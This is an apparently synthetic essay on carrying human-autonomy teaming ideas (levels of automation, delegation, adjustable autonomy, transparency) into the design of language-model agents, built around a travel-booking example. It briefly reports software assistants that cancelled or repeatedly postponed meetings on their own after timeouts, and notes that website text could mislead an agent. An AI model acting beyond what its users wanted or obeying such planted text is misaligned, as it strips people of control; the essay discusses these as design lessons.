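# Human-autonomy teaming concepts in the design of language-model agents

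## What human-autonomy teaming asked for, and what a language-model agent is

Human-autonomy teaming is a research program, mainly of the 2010s, on how to design autonomous systems that work with people as teammates. It grew out of human factors, the study of how people and machines perform together, and many of its best-known ideas came from researchers at NASA and in American military laboratories. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as collaboration between humans and autonomous agents that depend on one another, hold distinct roles and work toward shared goals.

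A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that runs in a loop, planning, calling software tools and acting on a user's behalf over many steps. Organizations already use these agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Their designers must decide how much an agent may do alone, what it should show while it works, and when it should stop and ask. Human factors researchers had already worked on the same choices for years, with pilots and drone operators in mind.

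### Brittle automation and misplaced trust

NASA's teaming group started from four faults in the automation of the time, which Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017) named in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*. The automation was brittle, because it ran well over a certain range of situations but needed a person near the limits of that range. It was opaque, because its displays did little to show what it was doing. People trusted it at the wrong times, relying on it where it was weak or leaving it off where it would have helped. And once they had handed a task over, they lost situation awareness, the human factors term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. As a result, they often recovered badly when the automation failed.

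*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of an airliner with ice on one wing. The autopilot corrects for the uneven lift without any sign to the crew, so the aircraft seems to be flying normally until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then has to take over late and unprepared, with the controls far from neutral, even though the autopilot may not have malfunctioned. The paper notes that the same general problem had played a part in several aviation accidents.

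Greater capability alone does not solve this problem. Lachter and colleagues observed that oversight became harder as automation became more complicated. They wanted operators to trust automation more when that was appropriate and less when it was not, rather than simply to trust it more.

### Ten challenges for a team player

The idea that better teamwork might help predates NASA's program. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers had to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability is how well users can see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability is how easily a person can stop, redirect or constrain the agent while it works. Operators need both because seeing a mistake coming helps little if they cannot steer around it.

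Two years later, Klein and colleagues returned to how people coordinate and asked what a machine would need to join in. They argued that joint activity has four requirements. Participants must be able to predict one another, and to direct one another as conditions change. They also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and can rely on. The fourth requirement, which underlies the others, is a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work together that the parties must keep renewing. It commits them to repairing misunderstandings they notice and to warning each other if they intend to drop out. For example, a driver who can no longer follow the ordinary rules of the road while rushing someone to the hospital turns on the emergency blinkers to warn everyone else.

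The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent should enter into the Compact and signal when it cannot do its part. It should be predictable and directable, and make its status, intentions and upcoming actions obvious. It should adequately model what its human partners are trying to do and interpret their signals. Its goals should be open to negotiation when the situation changes, and its planning software should treat every plan as tentative. It should help direct people's attention to what matters and limit the time and effort that all this coordination takes.

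These demands conflict, as the paper acknowledges. Making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable, so that a person is less able to anticipate what it will do next. The more a system adjusts to an operator's habits, the less willing the operator may be to adjust to the system. Attention raises a similar difficulty, because an alarm with a fixed threshold will usually sound either too early, and so too often, or too late to be useful.

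Klein and colleagues did not think the machines of 2004 could meet the full list, and they foresaw none that could. They expected that, at best, some future agent might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and grasping little nuance.

### Transparency as shared awareness and shared intent

Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher, thought an operator needed more than to see what the machine was doing. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, criticized earlier work for limiting transparency to explanations of odd behavior and reliability figures. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, define transparency as a means of giving a person and a machine "shared intent and shared awareness". Shared intent means that each knows what the other is trying to achieve. Shared awareness covers the current step, progress and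 obstacles, outside conditions, and who is responsible for what.

Suppose a search-and-rescue drone hovers over one spot for several minutes. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but if the drone is supposed to be flying home, the same hovering means something has gone wrong. The operator can tell the two cases apart only by knowing the drone's current goal.

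Lyons sorted the information such an operator needs into several models. Some describe the machine to the operator, covering its purpose, its current task and progress, how it makes decisions, and its assessment of the environment. Others show what the machine has registered about the operator and the team, so communication has to run both ways. This information includes the division of labor, the current level of automation (a rank on a scale of how much the machine decides and does alone), and the operator's workload or fatigue.

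When Lyons wrote, the full model was a proposal, and the evidence covered only parts of it. In one experiment he cites, people used an automated aid to find targets in wooded scenery, and their trust recovered faster after an error if they had learned why the aid sometimes failed. Few studies had measured how transparency affected the joint performance of person and robot. Lyons and Havig also warned that irrelevant or excessive information can leave users less certain than before, which designers of verbose software might consider.

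### NASA's tenets

NASA's version was the most compact. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022) summarizes it in three tenets:

- communication in both directions about the goals of the mission and the reasons for decisions;
- transparency about what the automation is doing and why;
- an interface through which the operator directs who does what, and can change it during the work.

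Lachter and colleagues tried out the tenets in a simulated ground station, where one operator monitored 30 aircraft with the help of automation. The operator's job included picking a new destination when weather, a system failure or a sick passenger forced a flight to divert. The original planning software produced a ranked list of airports. The researchers added the reasoning behind each ranking and the weight of each factor, along with sliders for changing the weights. Pilots had found the software's numerical output misleading, so the new display used ordinary words. The operator could also call up a "play", a ready-made plan that divided tasks between the operator and the automation.

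Participants rated their overall preference for the new station at 8.5 out of 9 and gave it 8.33 for reducing their workload. The workload scores collected during the simulation are weaker evidence. They averaged 1.7 with the teaming tools and 2.3 without them, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .07). Because the researchers compared the whole package with its absence, the result cannot show which tenet was responsible for any improvement. They also reported that there were too many announcements, that voice control was poor, and that participants did not always understand what a play was for.

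Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, added shared situation awareness and meaningful human control to the list, and by meaningful control he meant more than a red button to switch the system off. He also wanted an operator to be able to ask the system why it chose airport A, how sure it is, and how close airport B came to being chosen, and to tell it facts it lacks, such as that emergency medical care near airport C is poor.

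Such exchanges go faster when partners have a shared mental model, meaning compatible understandings of the task, the roles and each other's likely behavior. Chen and colleagues split the concept into a task model, which covers goals and procedures, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. Partners can share the first without the second, as when a flight crew agrees on the destination but not on who should call the tower.

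The National Academies committee reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the word "team" because he feared that talk of teammates would mislead and then disappoint users. He preferred terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. The committee kept the metaphor because researchers define a team as a group whose members depend on one another, and it denied that this makes the members equal in authority or responsibility. The disagreement matters less to designers than it might seem, because a supertool also needs to be observable and directable. The committee expected teaming to help only if people could understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make good decisions using its input, and control it in time.

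### Trained operators and machines with known functions

The people in these frameworks are pilots, dispatchers, soldiers and controllers, and the machines have jobs that everyone knows in advance. A diversion planner, for example, may recommend a bad airport, but it will not do anything other than recommend airports.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which participants chose among plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, or accepted or rejected a computer's advice for keeping simulated aircraft apart. The participants were not always professionals. For one experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), researchers at the University of Western Australia recruited 73 undergraduates, who picked the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 150 missions. Lyons had advised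 caution about studies that give novices a short session with a robot, because a deep understanding of the system could change how people rely on it. He saw training and the interface as the two main routes to transparency.

The field has since widened. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that general workplace and team studies formed the largest group, with games, aviation, defense, emergency response and healthcare also well represented. They see a shift since 2020 from controlled demonstrations toward applied settings. But the founding concepts predate that shift, and they assume that the machine does few enough things for a user to learn them and that the user has already done so.

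### The loop inside a language-model agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that software around the model turns it into an agent. This software, which they call the harness, translates the model's output into actions and the results back into input. The system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, where the loop waits for a person. Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" in the sense that it produces output people would associate with planning if it came from a human.

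*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes how a single turn works. The model receives the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. It usually outputs a passage of "reasoning" and an action, written as code that uses one of the available tools. The program runs the code and appends the result as the next observation. An output with no action becomes the final answer. *ComplexMCP* (2026) traces this pattern to work by Yao and colleagues in 2022, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it over planning everything at once, because an agent that sees the result of each step can correct itself. The loop also needs a limit, because without one an agent can keep calling the model and its tools indefinitely, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes.

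Two runs of the same request can take different paths. At each point a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, a procedure known as sampling. *GABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, expresses this for a whole task. The agent draws a plan from a probability distribution that depends on the user's request $x$, and then draws the output $y_j$ of each step:

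$$y_j \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\; y_{<j},\; p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the plan's entry for step $j$, $y_{<j}$ stands for the outputs of all earlier steps, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". Each draw depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference carries forward into later steps.

Suppose, as an illustration, that at each of ten steps the model has two reasonable ways to proceed, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 regardless of what came before. Two runs agree at any one step with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and at all ten with probability 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.0014. A developer can remove most of this variation by having the software always choose the most likely continuation. But the websites the agent visits will still change from one hour to the next, and Reid and colleagues note that models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of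 a request.

A reliable agent succeeds consistently across repeated trials, but it may take different steps each time. Predictability is whether the user can foresee those steps, some of which may involve spending money.

Lachter and colleagues thought that two-way communication might not suit automation that lacks structure, such as neural networks. A language model is a neural network, yet it will answer Shively's questions about airport A in fluent English, which no automated flight planner of 2017 could do. It is unclear how far people can rely on such an answer, because the model produces its "reasoning", like all its text, by predicting what is likely to come next.

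### Booking travel for four

In a hypothetical example, an office manager types one request to an agent to book conference travel for four colleagues on a budget of $6,000. On its first turn, the model calls a flight-search tool. The harness runs the search and returns the fares, and on the next turn the model searches for hotels. Each person's flight costs $650 and their room costs $220 a night for three nights, so the total for four people is $5,240.

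That is comfortable only if the budget doesn't have to cover the conference fee, which adds $300 a person and brings the total to $6,440. The user did not say whether the budget had to cover the fee, which airport each person would leave from, whether anyone would share a room, or whether a refundable ticket was worth paying extra for. A human assistant who had booked the group's travel before would know some of this and ask about the rest.

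The steps also differ in what they commit the manager to, since the agent can repeat a search but can't undo the purchase of a nonrefundable ticket. *Agentic Large Language Models* advises that in high-stakes uses an agent should pause for human confirmation before any irreversible action, which here means before each purchase.

Then one of the four travelers withdraws after the agent has bought two tickets, including theirs. The traveler has met the Basic Compact's requirement by emailing the manager. But the agent's next observation will be a list of hotel rooms, and it will keep booking for four unless the manager can interrupt it or the harness checks for new messages. The manager needs to find out what the agent has already bought, stop the remaining purchases and restate the goal for three people, with $650 already spent and perhaps a smaller budget. No one has trained the manager for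 this, and the agent may never have followed quite this sequence of steps before.

Teaming researchers would recognize most of what the manager needs, and current agents have a feature corresponding to each item. The table matches these needs to features by function, regardless of where the features came from.

| Teaming idea | Counterpart in a language-model agent | In the invented booking |
|---|---|---|
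| Predictability | Plan preview: a list of intended steps, shown before the agent carries them out | Four flights and four rooms for $5,240, before any purchase |
| Shared intent and common ground | Clarifying question: the agent asks what the user wants before it acts | "Does the $6,000 include conference fees?" |
| Observability and situation awareness | Progress display: the current step, results so far and what comes next | Two tickets bought, hotel search under way |
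| Directability | Interruption: the user stops or redirects the agent during the work | The manager halts the booking when a traveler withdraws |
| Task allocation under the operator's direction | Delegation settings: rules for what the agent may do alone and what needs an approval request | Search freely, ask before every purchase |

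## Choosing a level of autonomy

In the travel-booking example, the agent searches freely but asks before every purchase. Designers have long tried to express such settings as a single number, called the level of automation. These numbers are convenient, but researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether they help designers build better systems.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea robots. In the 1970s human divers were nearing the limits of safe depth, but engineers could not yet build a robot that worked on the seabed by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person on the surface could share control with a computer. Most people then thought of a system as either automated or not, according to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*,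 and the levels were a reply to that idea. Later authors usually print them in a condensed form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
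| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, without regard to the person |

The ten levels measure several different things. Levels 2 to 4 describe how far the computer narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 describe who authorizes the action, and levels 7 to 9 describe what the person learns afterwards. All ten cover a single decision and the action that follows it, so they leave out how the computer gathered and interpreted its information.

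Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The designer chooses a level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. To do this, the designer considers how each level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then weighs the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

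Splitting the stages of a task between a person and a computer can improve performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets and, in one condition, the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task in that condition than when the computer did everything, and they made fewer tracking errors with either kind of automation than under manual control.

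The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a larger set of studies. Automation that handles an entire function, from gathering data to acting, leaves people least aware of what is happening and least prepared to step in when it fails. Automation that helps people understand the situation carries the least risk of this. Intermediate levels of automation give people better situation awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to make up for being out of the loop.

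### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have revived numbered scales of autonomy for language-model agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role.

| Level and user's role | Controls the agent must offer | In the travel booking |
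|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | The manager picks the flights and asks the agent to compare two fares |
| 2. Collaborator | Either side can hand over control, and both see the same record of progress | The agent books flights while the manager books the hotel |
| 3. Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent asks whether the travelers prefer shorter flights or cheaper ones |
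| 4. Approver | Approval requests for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | The agent chooses flights and asks for permission to buy |
| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent books everything, and the manager can read the log or shut it down |

In one example, an agent researches the economic impact of generative AI at different levels of autonomy, using the same model, tools and computer. At level 2, the user can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time. At level 3, the user can pause the agent and request changes but can't take over. At level 4, the agent displays its plan without inviting comments and contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Before writing the final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to approve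 it.

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had already included an autonomy scale. After level 0 (no AI), its levels are named for the machine's role instead of the user's: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The two scales are easy to confuse because both include a consultant. Morris and colleagues use the word for an AI that helps when someone calls on it, one step below a collaborator, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent asks for advice, one step above a collaborator. An agent "at the consultant level" might therefore do very little alone or a great deal, depending on the scale.

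Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels of driving automation defined by the standards body SAE International. Their scale has six steps, from no autonomy to full autonomy, and is one of four ratings they give an agent. The others cover how much the agent can affect its environment, how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The SAE scheme does not fully carry over to agents, because most of its levels apply within stated conditions, such as certain roads and weather. A carmaker can list these conditions, but it is much harder to write such a list for an agent that accepts any request in English.

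### Rating the travel agent

When the agent asks before every purchase, the manager is an approver, so the agent is at level 4 on the five-role scale. On the four-stage model, the agent's level of autonomy varies from stage to stage.

| Stage | Who does what | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The agent chooses which sites and dates to search | High |
| Analyzing it | The agent compares fares, discards most of them and totals the cost | High |
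| Deciding | The agent proposes one itinerary, and the manager accepts or rejects it | Medium |
| Acting | The agent pays only after the manager approves | Medium |

Suppose the agent drops every fare with a connection, so it proposes the $650 direct flights and never shows a $590 alternative. The manager approves all four tickets and spends $240 more than necessary. The manager has no reason to suspect the mistake, because the agent made it during analysis, before asking for approval. Level 4 would also include an agent that displayed the cheapest fares next to its own pick, and an agent that asked permission only for purchases above $1,000. The second agent would buy all four tickets without asking.

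The level of autonomy also changes during the job. The manager is briefly a consultant when the agent asks whether the $6,000 covers the conference fees, and becomes an operator after stopping the run to finish the booking by hand.

### The dispute over levels

Military researchers had encountered the same problems with drones. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force, advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The task force argued that a drone carries out many functions at once and each may need a different division of labor, so one aircraft can be at several levels at the same time. Planners had nevertheless treated the levels as a roadmap and worked toward the higher ones. This drew their attention from the operators to the machine, and the services then needed extra people to cover the gaps.

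The task force wanted designers to ask who handles each function for every role from vehicle operator to mission commander, and how that changes between takeoff and landing. Designers should also ask what gets worse when something else improves. For instance, an algorithm that finds the best plan for expected conditions may handle unexpected ones poorly. The task force partly blamed readers of the original scale, who had turned a vocabulary for describing a moment of shared control into a development plan. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* agrees that the 1978 scale was never intended to guide design.

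In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) backed the recommendation and added objections to levels of autonomy. It is not always clear which of two actions is "higher" on a scale. Levels encourage designers to picture simultaneous activities as a sequence. They describe how to distribute tasks but not how partners can help each other perform them. They also give designers little help in turning an analysis into software.

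The argument continued in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, some of whose articles appeared online in 2017. David Kaber opened the issue by questioning the assumptions behind frameworks of levels. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, later summarized that article as saying that designers needed fuller accounts of how people respond to each level. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the four-stage model and thought that simplifying some parts and elaborating others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went further than Kaber, doubting that the levels predict human performance well enough to guide decisions in complex workplaces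 and asking why the field was so attached to them.

Christopher Miller objected to levels of any kind because they divide a continuous space with many dimensions into blocks and treat everything inside a block as alike. He gave the example of an ordinary email filter, which no single level describes accurately. Mica Endsley defended levels, and the National Academies committee sided with Endsley and counted Kaber as another defender. They argued that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, allow researchers to measure the effects of automation systematically, and can change during the work. Designers also have to decide how much to automate, whatever they call it.

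The two sides were partly talking about different uses of autonomy levels. Researchers can vary the level in an experiment to compare arrangements, and much of what the National Academies reported about situation awareness depends on such comparisons. But a level doesn't work as the specification of a whole product, for the reasons the task force gave.

### What the new scales inherit

The complaint that levels ignore the person mostly doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues, because they define each level by what the user does. Their list of required controls also gives designers a starting point. But they classify entire products, placing the coding agent Devin at level 4, for example, so the objection to assigning one level to a whole mission still applies.

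"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" makes its best case for levels when it uses them as ceilings. It proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or the environment changed. A ceiling would be useful to a regulator or a buyer, but the developer would still have to work out details such as which purchases need approval.

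Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on three properties besides autonomy, which they could cite in reply to the objection that autonomy isn't one thing. But they still rate autonomy itself with a single number, which can't show that an agent compares fares on its own but pays only with permission.

Autonomy levels can be read as a roadmap toward more automation. An essay from Technology and Society criticizes the driving levels for implying such a progression without addressing whether the end point is desirable. Feng and colleagues reject that reading of their own scale, arguing that developers can build effective agents at every level. They criticize earlier frameworks, including that of Morris and colleagues, for suggesting that powerful capabilities belong at the higher levels. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Morris and colleagues tie higher levels to greater capability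 but add that a lower level may remain preferable for some tasks, including for safety reasons.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more broadly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a limited one run unattended on a simple job. Bradshaw and colleagues had made almost the same distinction between self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. They warned that designers must balance the two. One error is to give a machine too little freedom, as NASA did when it distrusted the advanced capabilities of its early Mars rovers and had a large team of engineers micromanage them. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

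A developer can set autonomy and capability separately, but a sensible level of autonomy depends on the agent's capability. At the approver level, unless the user has listed every case in advance, the agent must recognize for itself which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard.

In the proposed test, an evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help at that point determines the agent's level. But that level would not distinguish an agent that needs help because its developer told it to wait for approval from one that can't do the tasks. Lowering the required success rate could also move an agent from approver level to observer level without any change to its design.

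### Risk rules built on levels

Two papers from July 2026 turn autonomy levels into rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five user roles as one input to a risk rating for organizations. An assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. A single 3 makes the agent high risk, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. Observer-level autonomy also makes it high risk. The paper's sample decision-support agent only advises people, at autonomy level 1 or 2, and its scores average 1.42, but it is rated high risk because it may handle regulated data.

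Their sample purchasing agent shows how much the risk rating depends on the assessor. They place it at level 3 and medium risk, with the lowest possible scores for reversibility and authority to act. But under their own rubric, irreversible actions score 3, and so does full authority to execute transactions. Applied literally, the rubric would make the travel agent high risk as soon as it could buy nonrefundable tickets, whatever its autonomy level. The company might then need third-party validation and even its board's approval to book four flights.

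*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, rates the autonomy of actions instead of whole agents. Its five levels come from the deciding and acting stages of the 2000 model. At level 0 a person does the work, at level 1 the machine advises, and at level 2 it acts after a person approves each action. At level 3 it acts alone within limits a person has set beforehand, and someone can still veto or halt it. At level 4 it acts without supervision.

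Five properties determine the highest level an action may have:

- how much harm a mistake would do;
- how easily someone can undo it;
- whether there is time for a person to review it;
- whether something independent of the model can check the result;
- whether an adversary can influence what the model sees.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in choosing a level of autonomy, because it "converts an error into a cost". Ghanem's framework lets an agent attack an isolated copy of a system at autonomy level 3 but requires approval for each live target. The framework is still a proposal, and Ghanem explains how others could test and refute its central claims.

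### A level for each action

For the travel agent, a designer can start with the four stages, decide what the manager needs to see at each, and then cap individual actions. Ghanem's rules, applied to the booking, give roughly these limits:

| Action | Highest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels | 3: alone, within set limits | A search does no harm, but a website could contain text that misleads the agent |
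| Reserve a room with free cancellation | 3: alone, within set limits | The manager can cancel, and ordinary software can check the price and dates |
| Buy a nonrefundable ticket | 2: approval for each purchase | Nobody can undo it, and there is usually time to look |
| Raise the $6,000 budget | The manager decides | It changes the agent's own limits |

One of Ghanem's conditions for level 2 is that the person should form a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. That is reasonable for a security engineer reviewing code, but it does not transfer well to booking travel, because a manager who had to pick a flight first would get little out of the agent. It would be more practical for the agent to show the cheapest fares it rejected and why, so that the manager could catch the missing $590 ticket.

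Some signs of a bad choice should appear soon after launch. If users often discover mistakes only after the agent has acted, or can't work out what it has done when they need to take over, at least one stage has too much automation. If they approve hundreds of routine requests and never change one, the level of autonomy may be too low, although they may also have stopped reading the requests.

Users may also not know what their role is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of theirs. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to issue a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. A company may also end up assigning staff to watch an agent it bought to save labor, as the armed services did with their drones.

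## Dividing the work between person and agent

A cap on each action determines what an agent is allowed to do, but not whether the agent or a person would do it better. For instance, the travel agent is allowed to search for hotels alone, but the manager may remember a better one from last year. Human factors researchers call the division of a job between person and machine "task allocation". Some of them wanted to let people delegate to machines much as they delegate to other people.

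### Calling a play

Christopher Miller objected to levels of automation and preferred to describe who does what in each task. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, he treats a job as a hierarchy of tasks, any of which a person can hand over. The method borrows from sports, where a coach calls a play and the players already know roughly what to do. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) defines a play by its goal and the acceptable behaviors of each player.

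Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator might choose the play "Airfield Denial". In the software's task model, this mission consists of a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and perhaps an attack on air defenses. The operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then let the planning software fill in the rest or specify details of any phase, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation. A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections. The planner reports when a plan is impossible, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

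The shared task model makes the short command possible. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that delegation requires one, so that a supervisor can hand over either a whole mission or one small part of it. Miller also lists five ways to delegate, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty:

| What the supervisor gives | What the subordinate must do | In the travel booking |
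|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | "Get four people to the conference for $6,000" |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | "Book the flights first, then the hotel" |
| Things to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it can't | "No overnight connections" |
| Things to include | Include them, or report that it can't | "Everyone stays at the conference hotel" |
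| A policy on what matters most | Get the best result by that standard | "Saving an hour of travel is worth $30" |

The combat aircraft prototype supported only two kinds of instruction, plans and things to include. A language-model agent accepts all five kinds in ordinary English, even in a single message, but the agent and the manager may not divide the job into the same parts. Pilots know what an airfield denial mission involves, but it's unclear whether "book the conference travel" includes the $300 registration fee. The manager also can't rely as much on the agent to report problems, because a language model can produce a confident plan for a trip that the budget doesn't cover.

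### Handing control back and forth

People can also decide in advance who will handle recurring situations, which some teaming researchers call a working agreement. For example, the manager might agree that the agent will rebook any canceled flight if the new fare is within $50 of the old one, and that the manager will handle every other change. The agreement works only if the person it names is available when the situation arises.

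Adjustable autonomy addresses that problem by letting a machine change its own autonomy during the work, passing decisions to a person or taking them back. Around 2001, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain that the first version learned from each user's choices when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant canceled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

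The assistants could only ask or act. Scerri and colleagues replaced this choice with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent decides instead. A strategy can also include a step D, which allows more time by changing the arrangements, for example by moving a meeting back 15 minutes.

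The agent compares strategies by their expected value. For a strategy that asks the human first and returns the decision to the agent at time $T$, this is:

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [Q_A(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

$P(t)$ is the probability density of the human answering at time $t$. $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, allowing for the harm a mistake would do. $W(t)$ is the loss to the team from waiting until $t$. The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers the rest. Adding a D step reduces later losses from waiting but adds a fixed loss of its own.

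The revised assistants ran around the clock for months and made thousands of these decisions, which the researchers considered sensible. Users sometimes wanted to make a decision themselves regardless of what the calculation recommended, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions.

### Three decisions in the travel booking

The same method works for the travel agent if every cost is in dollars. In this invented example, lower quality counts as a higher expected cost of mistakes. The coordination cost covers the manager's time and any fee for rearranging the work.

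| Decision | Who acts | Mistakes | Delay | Coordination | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fares to shortlist | **Agent** | $40 | $0 | $0 | **$40** |
| | Manager | $20 | $0 | $80 | $100 |
| Who shares a room | Agent | $60 | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| | **Manager** | $0 | $0 | $5 | **$5** |
| Whether to buy the four tickets | Agent, at once | $130 | $0 | $0 | $130 |
| | Manager, however long it takes | $13 | $96 | $5 | $114 |
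| | Manager for an hour, then agent | $60 | $0 | $5 | $65 |
| | **Manager, with the fares on hold after an hour** | $13 | $0 | $21 | **$34** |

The agent should shortlist the fares. It has a one-in-six chance of missing a $240 saving. The manager would halve that risk, which would save $20 on average, but the search would take two hours of the manager's time, worth $80. The manager should decide who shares a room, because the agent could only guess. The guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs $200 to fix, so guessing costs $60 on average, while asking takes about $5 of the manager's time. The agent can look for flights while it waits for the answer, so the delay does no harm.

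For the purchase, suppose that an agent acting alone has a one-in-five chance of wasting a $650 ticket, perhaps because a traveler has withdrawn. The manager's check cuts the chance to one in fifty. The manager has a 60% chance of answering within an hour, and otherwise answers the next morning, when the four fares have risen by $240 in total. Asking and waiting for the answer is then only slightly better than buying at once. It is much better to ask and, if no answer comes within an hour, pay the airline $40 to hold the fares overnight.

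If the hold cost more than about $117, letting the agent buy the tickets after an hour would be cheaper. A manager who wants to approve every nonrefundable purchase could still forbid that. A real agent would have to estimate these figures, including its own error rate and how soon the manager is likely to reply.

### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that treats the user as a member of its team of agents. The system browses the web, runs code and works with files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan that divides a job into steps and assigns each step to a specialized agent or to the user. Microsoft has since adapted the system to run on smaller models and consumer hardware.

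The system has six ways for the user and the agents to work together:

- Co-planning: the Orchestrator asks about anything unclear and drafts a plan, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts.
- Co-tasking: the user can pause the work or take over the browser, and the Orchestrator can ask the user for help.
- Action approval: the system asks permission for actions that developers have marked as irreversible, and a language model judges the doubtful ones.
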